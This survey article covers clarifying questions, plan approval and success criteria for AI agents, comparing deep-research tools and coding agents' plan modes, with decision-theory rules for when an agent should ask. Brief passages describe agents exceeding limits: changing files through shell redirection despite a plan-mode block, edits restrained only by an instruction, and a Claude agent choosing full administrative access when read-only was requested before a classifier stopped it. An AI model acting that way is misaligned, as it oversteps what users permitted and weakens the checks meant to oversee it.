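# Clarifying questions and approval of plans and success criteria before AI agents begin open-ended tasks

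## What it means for an agent to ask or confirm before it starts

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task for a person by taking actions such as searching the web, reading and editing files, running code or filling in forms. Many agents start work as soon as they receive a request. Others first ask the user what the request means, or show the user a plan and wait for approval. Deep-research tools, which search for a long time and return a report with citations, and coding agents, which change the files of a software project, both use such pauses. In both, a misunderstanding at the start can ruin all the later work, and the user may not discover it until the work is finished.

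The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. This section uses the plainer definition in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, in which an agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools to reach specific goals, and adapts as inputs and circumstances change.

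All of these definitions stress independence, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that stopping to ask does not make an agent a lesser one. It treats autonomy as a decision the developer makes, separate from how capable the system is, and describes levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator (who does most of the planning) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A developer can therefore have even a very capable agent consult its user before each action.

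Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Improve our sign-up page." The user might want more visitors to complete the form, the page to load faster, or disabled visitors to be able to use it. Whichever the user wants, the task is open-ended because many different results would be acceptable and there is no single correct answer to compare them with.

Test designers for open-ended tasks avoid this problem by writing success criteria, which are stated tests for judging the finished work. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, one task is to find a studio flat to rent. The criteria require, among other things, that the monthly cost of each recommended flat add up correctly and stay under a cap, so different sets of flats can pass. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also uses lists of criteria, because a single suite of hidden software tests would require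 every valid solution to take the same form.

### Several readings, or something missing

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a request can fall short. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each leading to a complete but different result. "Improve our sign-up page" is ambiguous because an agent could do excellent work on loading speed when the user cared about accessibility. Other requests have only one reading but lack a fact the agent needs. "Let members of our partner organisation sign up with their existing accounts" is clear, but the agent cannot finish until it knows which organisation the user means.

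An agent doesn't need to ask the user about every missing fact. It can find the file that contains the form, for example, by searching the project. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at information whose absence would keep an expert from producing a successful solution, which excludes whatever a competent programmer would work out alone. The agent often has to search before it can tell whether a detail, such as the name of the partner organisation, is in a configuration file or known only to the user.

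Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for cases where a request is missing a fact. Others use the word more broadly, for any request that leaves out information the agent needs to deliver what the user wants. The broader use is more convenient because it also covers ambiguous requests, where the missing information is which meaning the user intended.

### What the agent can do with the request

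The agent can guess and keep quiet about it. It picks a reading, works for half an hour, and the user then sees:

> Done. I cut the sign-up form from seven fields to three and made the button larger.

A user who wanted a faster page can tell from this message what the agent guessed, but too late to save the half hour. The guess is harder to spot in a research report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, warn that a deep-research agent can produce a report whose citations all look sound but which addresses a wider or neighbouring question instead of the user's. They label an agent "Unaware" when it shows no sign of noticing the gap. A model that shows no sign may still have been able to notice. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that language models often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer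 directly when simply given the question.

A stated assumption is a guess about the user's intent that the agent discloses and then acts on without waiting for an answer:

> I'm taking "improve" to mean that more visitors should complete the form, so I'll shorten it. Stop me if you meant something else.

Stating assumptions while starting work takes the user almost no effort when the agent's guesses are right. When a guess is wrong, the user can prevent the mistake only by reading the message before the agent finishes, which someone away at lunch won't do. The agent can also disclose only the guesses it recognises as guesses. If an agent building a web page hasn't considered that some visitors might use a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud to blind users), its stated assumptions won't mention this.

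With a clarifying question the agent waits. Such a question asks the user to supply missing information or to choose between readings:

> What matters most here: more completed sign-ups, faster loading, or better access for disabled visitors?

The reply can tell the agent something it had no means of finding out, even something the question did not anticipate, such as "none of those, we're drowning in fake accounts". But the user has to be able to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of questions in software engineering, reports that answerable questions tend to concern behaviour the user can observe and to avoid the internal workings of a program, which the user would not know. A marketing manager can say whether people abandon the form halfway, but probably not whether the server or the browser should check the email address. Wen and colleagues add that in research tasks, people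 may not yet have a clear idea of what they need to know, or may lack the technical words for it.

The agent can instead propose a plan:

> 1. Cut the form from seven fields to three.
> 2. Replace the drop-down menus with sliders.
> 3. Remove the email confirmation step.
> 4. Run the existing tests.
>
> Shall I go ahead?

In plan approval, the user accepts, rejects or edits such steps before work begins. Some coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent may read and ask questions but should not change project files until the user accepts the plan. A plan shows clearly how the agent intends to do the task, so a user who needs confirmed email addresses will object to the third step. But it only implies the goal, which the user has to infer. An attentive user might notice that no step concerns loading speed and conclude that the agent has a different aim.

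Or the agent can propose the success criteria themselves, and ask the user to approve them before it starts, a step called criteria confirmation:

> I'll count this as a success if we get 10% more completed sign-ups next month than this month. Is that right?

Here the goal is explicit, so a user who cares about access has a fair chance of noticing that the agent has misread the request. But the message leaves out how the agent will reach that goal, so no one could tell from it that the email confirmation is missing. An agent can combine these moves by asking a question, then presenting a plan with criteria attached.

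### Answers and approvals

A clarifying question and a request for approval both make the user stop and respond. The answer to a clarifying question gives the agent new information, whereas a bare "yes" or "no" to a request for approval only accepts or rejects what the agent has already proposed.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, and only when both replies are equally likely beforehand. If a user approves 95% of all plans, the average reply carries about 0.29 bits. A free choice among the three readings of "improve" carries up to 1.58 bits, and a sentence in the user's own words can carry far more. Bits do not measure usefulness, since a long answer may be irrelevant, but the comparison shows why an agent learns so little from a habitual "yes". If a user would have approved the plan with or without a fault, the agent learns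 nothing from the approval about whether the plan has one. Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without examining it well enough to notice a fault.

The boundary between asking and confirming is less sharp in actual products. Anthropic explains in its guide for developers who build on its agent software that the model writes both the clarifying questions and two to four options for each. Anthropic concedes that these options "won't always cover what users want" and tells developers to add an "Other" choice with a free-text field. Without that choice, a multiple-choice question confines the user to the agent's framing, much as an approval does. Approvals can also let users go beyond that framing. In Feng and colleagues' account, a user in the collaborator role edits the plan directly, and a user in the consultant role says what should change and gets a new plan back. A user who crosses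 out "remove the email confirmation step" and writes "we need real addresses" supplies the information that a good question would have drawn out, but has to notice the problem unprompted.

### How a criterion can succeed while the purpose fails

A measurable criterion can miss the reason for a user's request, even though it looks like the safest thing to approve because everyone can later check whether the agent met it. Suppose a user writes "improve our sign-up page" because people who use screen readers have complained, and the agent proposes a target of 10% more completed sign-ups. The page has 10,000 visitors a month, and 2,000 of them complete the form, including 40 of the 200 who use screen readers. The user approves the target because more sign-ups are always welcome.

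The agent shortens the form and replaces the menus with sliders that screen readers cannot operate. The next month, with the same number of visitors, 2,240 people sign up, which is a 12% rise and well above the target. Only 10 of them used a screen reader. The agent has met the approved criterion but worsened the problem the user set out to fix.

The user approved the proposal easily because nothing in it was false. To object, they would have had to notice that something was missing. A longer list of criteria would help, and it might need to be about as long as the lists in the benchmark *sudo L7*, whose tasks have a median of 22 criteria each. A quarter of all the criteria concern avoiding a plausible mistake, such as breaking a neighbouring part of the program, and a single headline number would leave all of those unchecked. But 22 criteria are a lot to read before any work has begun, and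 a user who skims them is again approving without checking.

The target also has smaller problems. "10% more" could mean 2,200 sign-ups, or 3,000 if it means a rise of ten percentage points in the share of visitors who sign up. The agent cannot check either figure when it finishes its edits, because the visitors have not arrived yet. People's standards can also change once they see actual outputs (researchers call this criteria drift), so a criterion that was right at the start may not be the one the user applies later.

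### Plan approval and permission prompts

Coding agents also ask permission for individual actions during the work, such as editing a file, running a command or deleting a folder. These permission prompts mostly guard against damage, while plan approval comes once, at the start, and concerns the direction of the whole job.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, separates approval of a plan from permission for individual actions, so a user can have either without the other. When the agent presents a plan, the user can accept it and let the agent proceed without routine prompts, accept it but review each edit, or send the agent back to keep planning. A user who accepts a plan for the sign-up page and reviews each edit might approve fifteen harmless edits without ever being asked whether the goal was a shorter form. Conversely, a user could agree to a sound plan and the agent could then run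 a command that deletes the customer records. Many granted permissions are therefore poor evidence that anyone examined the aim of the work.

### What the evidence has to settle

Whether an agent should ask or seek approval before it starts depends first on whether doing so would bring the finished work closer to what the user wanted. The expected improvement from learning an answer before acting is called the value of information, and it is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer.

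However, questions and reviews impose a user burden, meaning the time and effort they take and the interruption and frustration they cause. Pu and colleagues list interruption among the drawbacks of asking, along with the delay while the agent waits and users' loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much.

The value of having users approve plans and success criteria also depends on how well they review them. A user may approve a proposal without checking it, or may read it carefully and still accept a faulty one because it looks competent. Both can lead to overreliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. If users seldom catch faults, an approval step adds work and gives them a false sense of control.

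Theoretical work sets out when a question should be worth the time and effort it takes. Many tests replace the person with a simulated user, a language model that has the full task description and answers the agent's questions. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study, the simulated user answers only from that description and says it doesn't have the information if the answer isn't there. Other experiments try to train models to ask better questions. Simulated users never tire or lose patience, so evidence about how much an agent's requests burden people, and how well people review what they are asked to approve, has to come from experiments with people, usage records of deployed agents, interviews, and practitioners' reports.

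## How current products ask questions and seek approval of plans and criteria

The deep-research tools in ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen ask the user questions or present a plan before starting a long search. Coding agents usually read the project's files first, so they can answer many questions themselves and ask the user only about the rest.

### Deep research

OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes three stages between a question typed into ChatGPT and the finished report. First, an intermediate model such as GPT-4.1 asks the user about preferences, goals or constraints. An intermediate model then combines the request and the answers into a more detailed prompt. The research model starts only after that, and its work can take tens of minutes.

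OpenAI gives developers sample instructions for the first two stages, using the example of a user who wants research on surfboards. The clarifying model should be concise, skip anything the user has already said, and do no research itself. The rewriting model should keep every detail the user gave and mark any missing essential details as open. For example, if the user gives a budget but no board length, the new prompt should allow any length. This differs from stating an assumption because the model doesn't guess, but the report may then spend pages on boards the user would never buy.

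The ban on research keeps the first stage quick, but it means the clarifying model has only its own knowledge. For example, if a user asks about a company that shares its name with another, a single search would show that the agent needs to ask which one the user means, but the clarifying model isn't allowed to search.

Since OpenAI's *Updates to deep research* (10 February 2026), ChatGPT users have also been able to edit a research plan before the search begins. In November 2026, OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, said that ChatGPT "may ask clarifying questions" and that it proposes a plan. The plan gives users a chance to catch misunderstandings that remain after the questions. OpenAI says users "can review and modify" the plan, but does not say that research waits until they accept it. Users can also interrupt the research to change its focus, so they can still correct a problem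 they missed in the plan.

OpenAI's research models do none of this when developers use them through its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model). The model "simply starts researching based on the input it receives", so the developer has to build any clarifying stage. OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* contains sample code for one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is teaching developers how to build deep research agents*, a triage agent checks the request, a clarifying agent asks questions if necessary, an instruction agent writes the research brief, and a research agent carries it out.

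The guide is better evidence of OpenAI's design than of what developers can still use. A *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum gave 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for versions of both models the guide covers, but the guide still named the models in August. By November, they were not on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with their having already been shut down.

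Google's Gemini app goes straight to a plan. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* explains that the user submits a question, Gemini writes a research plan, and the user can click "Edit plan" before clicking "Start research". An interviewee in Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* tells users not to overthink the first request, because they can change the plan afterwards. This moves effort from writing the request to reading the plan. For example, someone who asks which electric car to buy but forgets to say they can't charge it at home has to notice that the plan doesn't cover public charging.

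On Google's API, the plan appears only if the developer turns on a setting called `collaborative_planning`. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* gives an example about the company's own computer chips. The agent returns a plan, the user asks for more on competitors' hardware and less on history, and the agent revises the plan. To approve it, the developer's software sends the next message with the setting turned off or left out. That change starts the research, whatever the message says (in the example, "Plan looks good!"). If a developer forgot to include the setting with a user's correction, the agent would presumably treat the correction as approval and begin.

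Qwen-Deep-Research, from the Chinese company Alibaba, asks questions by default even on the API. In an example in Alibaba Cloud's *Deep research (Qwen-Deep-Research)*, a user requests research on artificial intelligence in education. The model asks which applications matter, and the user names personalised learning. The developer's software then sends the whole exchange back to the model, which writes an outline, searches over several rounds and produces the report. In the documented workflow, the user answers the question but does not approve the outline. Alibaba includes the question to keep a slow search from "going off track", though a developer can skip it by setting `enable_feedback` to false. MS-Agent's *Deep Research*, a workflow in a toolkit for building agents, automatically skips its clarifying stage when the request is already precise enough.

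Defaults matter because many people use these models through other companies' products. A developer who keeps the default settings gets no questions from OpenAI's API and no plan to review from Google's, but does get a question from Alibaba's.

### Plan mode, step by step

Given the request "Improve our sign-up page", a coding agent in plan mode should start by finding the form, the code that checks what visitors type, and the existing tests. Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal, has tools for reading and searching files at this stage. Google released its plan mode in March 2026. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) also introduced a tool named `ask_user`, which lets the agent pause its reading to ask the user a question, with or without options to choose from. Its examples include asking which of two architectures to use and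 where to find a hidden configuration file.

Whether an agent asks questions depends largely on the developer's written instructions to the model. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, 2025) describes four phases in Claude Code's plan mode instructions as of December 2025. The model should first read the code and question the user, then design an approach, then check the design against the request and clear up any remaining questions, and finally write the plan.

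OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent, Codex, put more weight on the agent finding things out for itself. A third-party copy of Codex's source code preserves versions from early 2026. The *plan mode* version that Baumann amended tells the model to remove unknowns "by discovering facts, not by asking the user", and to resolve whatever it can by exploring before it turns to the user. This is close to the threshold that Vijayvargiya and colleagues set for missing information.

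The two companies also wanted different plans. Anthropic told Claude Code to write a plan that a user could scan quickly and that contained only the recommended approach. In its *plan prompt* for Codex, OpenAI asked for a "decision complete" plan, detailed enough that whoever carried it out would have nothing left to decide. A short plan is easier to read but doesn't show every choice, while a complete one may be too long to read carefully. Baumann's amendment addressed the length by having Codex first show a brief summary of its direction and draft the full plan only after the user approved the summary.

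The plan then goes to an approval screen. In Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, the user can comment on particular lines before approving the plan or requesting changes, according to xAI's *Plan Mode*. The screen opens even if the plan is empty. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the user can edit the plan as a file or through chat and save it where colleagues can read it, according to Cursor's *Plan Mode*.

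In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally moves the user from one mode to the next, but Anthropic warns that pressing it at the approval prompt approves the plan. A user who wants to leave without approving has to press Escape first.

Some descriptions of Codex conflict over whether it has a dedicated switch for plan mode. A reply to jon.power in the OpenAI forum thread *Plan Mode in Codex. Similar to Claude code* says that it doesn't and that users get a plan by asking for one. But Real Python's lesson *Using Plan Mode in Codex CLI* shows a `/plan` command that turns the mode on in the terminal version.

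| Tool | What opens plan mode | How the user changes the plan | What starts the work | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shift+Tab or `/plan` | Edits it in a text editor, or tells the agent what to change | Choosing an approval option | Anthropic |
| Gemini CLI | Shift+Tab, `/plan` or a request in plain words | Discusses it with the agent | Switching to a mode that allows edits | Kipruto and colleagues |
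| Grok Build | Shift+Tab, `/plan` or the agent's own decision | Comments on lines or writes notes | Pressing "a" on the approval screen | xAI |
| Cursor | Shift+Tab, which Cursor sometimes suggests | Edits the file or uses chat | Clicking to build | Cursor |
| Codex | `/plan` | Discusses it with the agent | Answering "Implement this plan?" | Real Python, OpenAI and Baumann |

### Who decides that a task needs a plan

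Planning a trivial change wastes time, so the makers advise users on when to plan. xAI recommends plan mode for unclear requirements and extensive restructuring, and suggests skipping it for renames, formatting and obvious bug fixes. OpenAI advises Codex users to ask for a plan when the task is "complex, ambiguous, or hard to describe well" (quoted in Vaughan, 2026, *Planning Mode in Practice*). Vaughan calls this advice correct but too vague to act on, and offers a decision tree. Under it, a well-specified change to a single file can go ahead at once, while unclear requirements or scope call for plan mode, with time for questions. He also shows how to make Codex reason longer over a plan for a new architecture than over one for an urgent fix.

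All of this advice assumes that somebody notices the ambiguity. The person who typed "Improve our sign-up page" knows what they meant and may see nothing unclear. Cursor suggests plan mode when the user types keywords that indicate a complex task, but a short, vague request might contain none of them. Grok Build can enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, and so could Claude Code when Ronacher examined it. The model then decides whether to plan, and Su and Cardie's results give some reason to doubt that it will act on an ambiguity it could recognise.

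### What the software blocks and what it leaves to the model

Tools with a plan mode only partly guarantee that nothing in the project will change until the user approves, though a user who turns it on probably expects a full guarantee.

Ronacher found that Claude Code could still use its file-editing tool during planning, though he had assumed that its tools became read-only. The agent used this tool to write the plan, and only an instruction that it "MUST NOT make any edits" kept it from making other edits. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, however, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. Anthropic may have added the block after Ronacher looked, or he may have been looking at the exception, since he habitually ran the agent with all permissions granted.

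An agent needs some shell commands, which are instructions typed to the operating system, to explore a project, but shell commands can also change files even when the agent's editing tools are blocked. xAI acknowledges that Grok Build rejects those tools during planning but still lets the agent change a file by redirecting a command's output into it. The block also doesn't apply to subagents, the helper agents to which the main one can hand part of a job. In Claude Code, a second model normally reviews shell commands during planning. If a user turns that review off, Claude Code asks for permission before running any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones.

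At its release, Gemini CLI restricted the agent to a subset of its tools and let it modify only its own plan files. In March 2026, OpenAI told Codex users to switch to a separate read-only mode if they wanted to plan without making changes. That mode is the better choice for users who need a guarantee against changes, because Codex's planning instructions leave the model to judge whether a borderline action counts as "doing the work".

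None of these blocks affects the quality of the questions or the plan. Claude Code can prevent an agent from editing a form until the user approves the plan, but that plan may still include sliders if the agent never asked whether visitors use screen readers. Approval also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan. Approving a plan in Claude Code moves the session into a mode that allows edits, and keeping to the agreed steps then depends mostly on the model.

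### Success criteria inside a plan

A plan can list every step without saying how anyone will judge the result. In Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson in a course for software teams, the engineer gives Claude an approved description of the change and explicitly asks for a plan that names the files to alter, the order of the work and "the tests that prove it". Claude drafts the plan, including the tests, and the engineer corrects and approves it. This comes close to criteria confirmation, though the user approves the steps and criteria together.

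Anthropic's example plan is for a page where insurance customers can check their claims. Under the heading "Proof", it lists two criteria: a test file must cover the four states a claim can be in, and a screenshot must match an approved mock-up. The second criterion is more independent of Claude, because people settled the design before Claude wrote the plan. The plan lists the test file among the files Claude will change, so Claude will write both the test and the code that has to pass it. An engineer who approves the first criterion is approving only a description of the test, and would have to open the file later to check the test itself.

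The lesson also tells engineers to ask, before accepting a plan, what the change could break, which step is riskiest, and which options Claude decided against. Asking about rejected options recovers information that Claude Code's instructions had told the model to leave out. Anthropic suggests revising the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could make the change from the plan alone. A senior engineer should approve the plan for any change that the organisation considers higher risk.

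The team then stores the approved plan with the code, and a later review compares the finished changes with it. This is a stronger check than an approval screen alone because someone returns to the criteria once there is a result to judge. However, Anthropic tells engineers to update the plan when the work departs from it. This keeps the document accurate, but finished code can then match the stored plan without matching what the engineer approved. To find the difference, a reviewer has to check the team's log, which records each revision and who accepted the plan. Anthropic proposes tracking how often finished changes match the plan, but a team could score perfectly on that measure by rewriting its plans.

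Most of this procedure depends on the team. Claude Code makes no edits until the engineer accepts a plan, but the engineer has to request the tests and the team has to arrange the later comparison. Anthropic suggests that teams consider adding a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point, to keep the plan and code consistent.

### Auto mode, and whether plan mode is dead

Claude Code used to start new sessions in Manual mode, in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. During 2026 Anthropic replaced this default with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) then announced it as the default for new sessions on the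 Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. A version released in late September extended the default to terminal sessions on every plan and to sessions in the code editor VS Code. In October Anthropic said that most of its Claude apps would also default to auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those of organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, and those that a developer's program launches without choosing a mode. Users can also set a different default.

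The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the classifier detected that Claude had chosen a role with full administrative control. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic justified the change partly by saying that users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject plans far more often.

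The classifier compares actions with the request, but this doesn't show which reading of an ambiguous request the user meant. Replacing drop-down menus with sliders is easy to undo, stays within the project and plausibly counts as improving a sign-up page. A classifier built to stop dangerous actions has no basis for blocking the change, even if the user only wanted to help people who use screen readers.

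Anthropic presented auto mode mainly as a safer way to handle permissions, but according to its documentation, the mode also "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions". Claude still asks questions when the user's prompt or a skill (a stored set of instructions for a type of task) explicitly relies on Claude asking.

In September 2026, a blog post titled *Plan mode is dead* drew nearly 500 comments on the forum Hacker News. Aleinikov (2026) repeated the claim in the subtitle of *Claude Code Modes Compared*, but he writes that Anthropic has neither removed nor deprecated the mode, and that what died is "its role as the default first step". He still prefers it for large restructurings and unfamiliar code.

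Anthropic's documentation supports the first half of this claim. In November it still explained how to enter plan mode, how to edit and approve a plan, and how to make planning the default for a project. The second half needs correcting, because auto mode replaced Manual mode, not plan mode, as the built-in default. If users usually started in plan mode, they did so out of habit, and Aleinikov gives no figures for how common that was. In August 2026, the month Anthropic began to change the default, its own lesson recommended starting in plan mode.

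The two modes also work together. The first option on Claude Code's approval screen accepts the plan and carries it out in auto mode, a workflow that Anthropic's lesson also describes. Similarly, turning on automatic approval of actions in xAI's Grok Build does not skip the review of a plan.

For users who never change a setting, the new default removes most permission prompts and some questions, and it doesn't add a plan. Unless Claude enters plan mode on its own, these users may not learn how it interpreted "Improve our sign-up page" until they see the new page.

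## When a question or an approval step is worth its cost

An agent told to "Improve our sign-up page" may guess correctly what the user means, in which case the user loses nothing if it doesn't ask. To decide whether to ask, the agent has to weigh how likely it is to guess wrong, and how bad the consequences would be, against the trouble to the user of answering a question.

### The ask-or-act rule

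Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants more completed sign-ups and a 30% chance that the user wants the page to work for disabled visitors. Working on the wrong goal wastes 60 minutes. If the agent guesses the more likely goal, it is wrong 30% of the time and wastes 18 minutes on average.

Suppose a question takes the user 3 minutes to answer, and the answer is right 90% of the time, since people sometimes misread questions or answer carelessly. An agent that asks and follows the answer loses 3 minutes every time and another 60 when the answer is wrong, for an average of 9. That is half the 18 minutes it would lose on average by guessing. But if the agent were already 90% sure, guessing would lose only 6 minutes on average, and asking would still lose 9.

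In general, let *p* be the probability of the likelier reading, *r* the probability that the user's answer is right, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of the question. Guessing loses (1 − *p*) × *L*, and asking loses *c* + (1 − *r*) × *L*. The agent should ask when

*c* < (*r* − *p*) × *L*

The right-hand side is the value of information, which is 12 minutes in the first example. With these figures, the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 0.85. If a wrong guess wasted only 10 minutes, that limit would fall to 0.6. If it wasted ten hours, the limit would rise to 0.895, but it could never pass 0.9, because beyond that point the agent's guess is more reliable than the user's answer. At *p* = 0.95, for example, the agent's first guess would still have a 68% probability of being right after the user chose the less likely reading. The agent should ignore such an answer, so it has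 no reason to ask.

The inequality assumes that there are only two readings, that mistaking either one for the other loses the same amount of time, that the user is equally reliable whichever they mean, and that nobody notices a mistake until the work is finished. The second assumption matters a lot. Suppose that overlooking a request about disabled access loses 200 minutes, while the opposite mistake still loses 60. On average, guessing "more sign-ups" then loses 60 minutes, guessing "access" loses 42, and asking loses about 13. If the agent guesses, it should therefore choose the less likely reading.

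*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of the rule to language models. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much better it could act after hearing the answer than it could now, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. It then subtracts a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no result is positive. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

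The exceptions were in a game that mixed guessing animals with higher-stakes medical diagnoses, where the method did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties for asking a question. At the highest penalty, the value-of-information agent scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should not do worse on average than never asking, so unless this was chance, the model's probabilities were probably wrong. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy less well for diagnoses than for animals.

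### Doing nothing, asking and acting

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used the same reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which describes LookOut, a program that estimated from an email whether its reader wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the reader, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, acting is worth 1 if the reader wants help and 0.2 if they don't. In the same two cases, doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 1, respectively, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.8. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the reader wants help is below about 22%, act if it is above about 86%, and ask in between. Similarly, the sign-up agent should ask if the probability that the user wants more sign-ups is between 15% and 85%.

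The thresholds depend on the person's situation as well as the task. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on other work, so a system should be surer before it acts. If the person is in a hurry, inaction does more harm, and the system should act even when it is less sure. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves.

A coding agent can also state its assumption and start work. Suppose the user notices a wrong assumption 70% of the time, after 5 wasted minutes. The average loss in the sign-up example is then about 6.5 minutes, less than the loss from asking. Asking becomes better if the user catches fewer than about 55% of wrong assumptions.

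Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that takes such later corrections into account. They tested it on ambiguous questions using a small Llama model. When its first answer was final, the agent reached its best score with an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. When a simulated user could correct that answer, it did about as well with two to four clarifying questions and corrections combined.

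Corrections from real people may be less helpful than those from simulated users. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people play a user who knows facts that a planning agent lacks. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An agent that relies on being corrected may therefore be told that its plan is wrong but not why.

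### How an agent chooses a question

An agent that has decided to ask a question still has to choose which one. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) gives the example of someone who needs help with Ubuntu settings. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can probably answer it and the answer is likely to matter. Asking for the make of their wifi card is less useful because the answer is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they run one exact version on one type of processor is too specific, since a "no" leaves almost every possibility open.

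Rao and Daumé score a question by estimating how useful the post would be with each possible answer added, then weighting each estimate by the answer's probability. They call this the expected value of perfect information. In decision theory, that term usually means the value of learning the truth for certain. In the sign-up example, that value would be 18 minutes, the most any question could be worth. Their score ranks questions against each other but doesn't subtract the burden of asking, so an agent can't use it to decide when not to ask.

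Choosing the single best question may matter less than avoiding bad ones. Rao and Daumé had pairs of experts judge ten candidate questions for each post. The experts seldom agreed on the best question, but one expert's favourite was usually at least acceptable to the other. For about half the posts, both experts accepted more than three of the same questions.

A different way to score questions is by how much they reduce uncertainty. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use expected information gain:

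EIG(*q*) = H(before) − Σ P(*a*) × H(after *a*)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over the possible answers *a* to the question *q*. One of their examples is a request for a function that searches for an item in a list. Four programs would fit this request. One returns true or false, two return the item's position but handle a missing item differently (one returns "None" and the other raises an error), and one returns a list of every position where the item appears.

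If the four programs are equally likely, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. It could ask, "Do you want positions, or just whether the item is there?" A quarter of the time, the answer identifies the program. Otherwise three programs remain, leaving 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58, or about 0.81 bits. "Should it return a single position?" splits the programs evenly and gains 1 bit. "What should happen if the item is missing?" gains all 2 bits, because each program does something different. Such open questions can gain more, but Kobalczyk and colleagues warn that they may take more effort to answer.

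The agent can't list every possible program, so it writes a sample of solutions and several candidate questions, works out the answer each solution implies for each question, and picks the question that divides the sample most evenly. In a guessing game and in coding tasks, this worked better than having the model choose a question directly. The advantage was smaller for more capable models, and it may be smaller still today because the study used models as old as GPT-3.5. Deng, Li and colleagues use information gain as a reward when training a model to ask questions (*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, 2026).

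### Information that would change nothing

An agent that chooses questions by information gain can choose ones of little use. Suppose the sign-up agent thinks the user is equally likely to want a blue or a green button, and changing the colour later takes one minute. A reliable answer gains 1 bit but saves only 30 seconds on average. Asking what "improve" means is worth 12 minutes, but an agent that maximised information gain would ask about the button instead. The "improve" question gains just 0.46 bits, because the agent already leans towards one reading and the answer may be wrong.

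Kobalczyk and colleagues allow for subtracting a penalty for asking from the gain, but the gain is measured in bits and the burden on the user is time and effort. Someone has to decide how many minutes a bit is worth, and, as with the button, one bit may be worth far less than another. Their method also does not determine when the agent has asked enough.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that if an agent updates its beliefs correctly and always picks the best available action, getting an answer can't make it worse off on average, leaving aside the burden of asking. Asking helps only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does.

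They also tested a version of their agent that maximised information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, that version and another that asked questions until it was sure enough came close to the original in correctness, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the original when the agent's first answer was final. These tests also used simulated users.

Even a fact that affects the outcome may not be worth asking about. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, an agent plans a blend of sweets using out-of-date ingredient prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so asking about it is useless. The true price of maltose does change the recipe, so it is worth asking about.

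Tang and colleagues test whether agents can tell which facts matter by pairing each fact that changes the best plan with a similar-sounding one that doesn't. For example, one delivery vehicle's early return time might change the route, while another's might not. Four leading models uncovered only slightly more of the facts that mattered (39–52%) than of those that didn't (32–41%).

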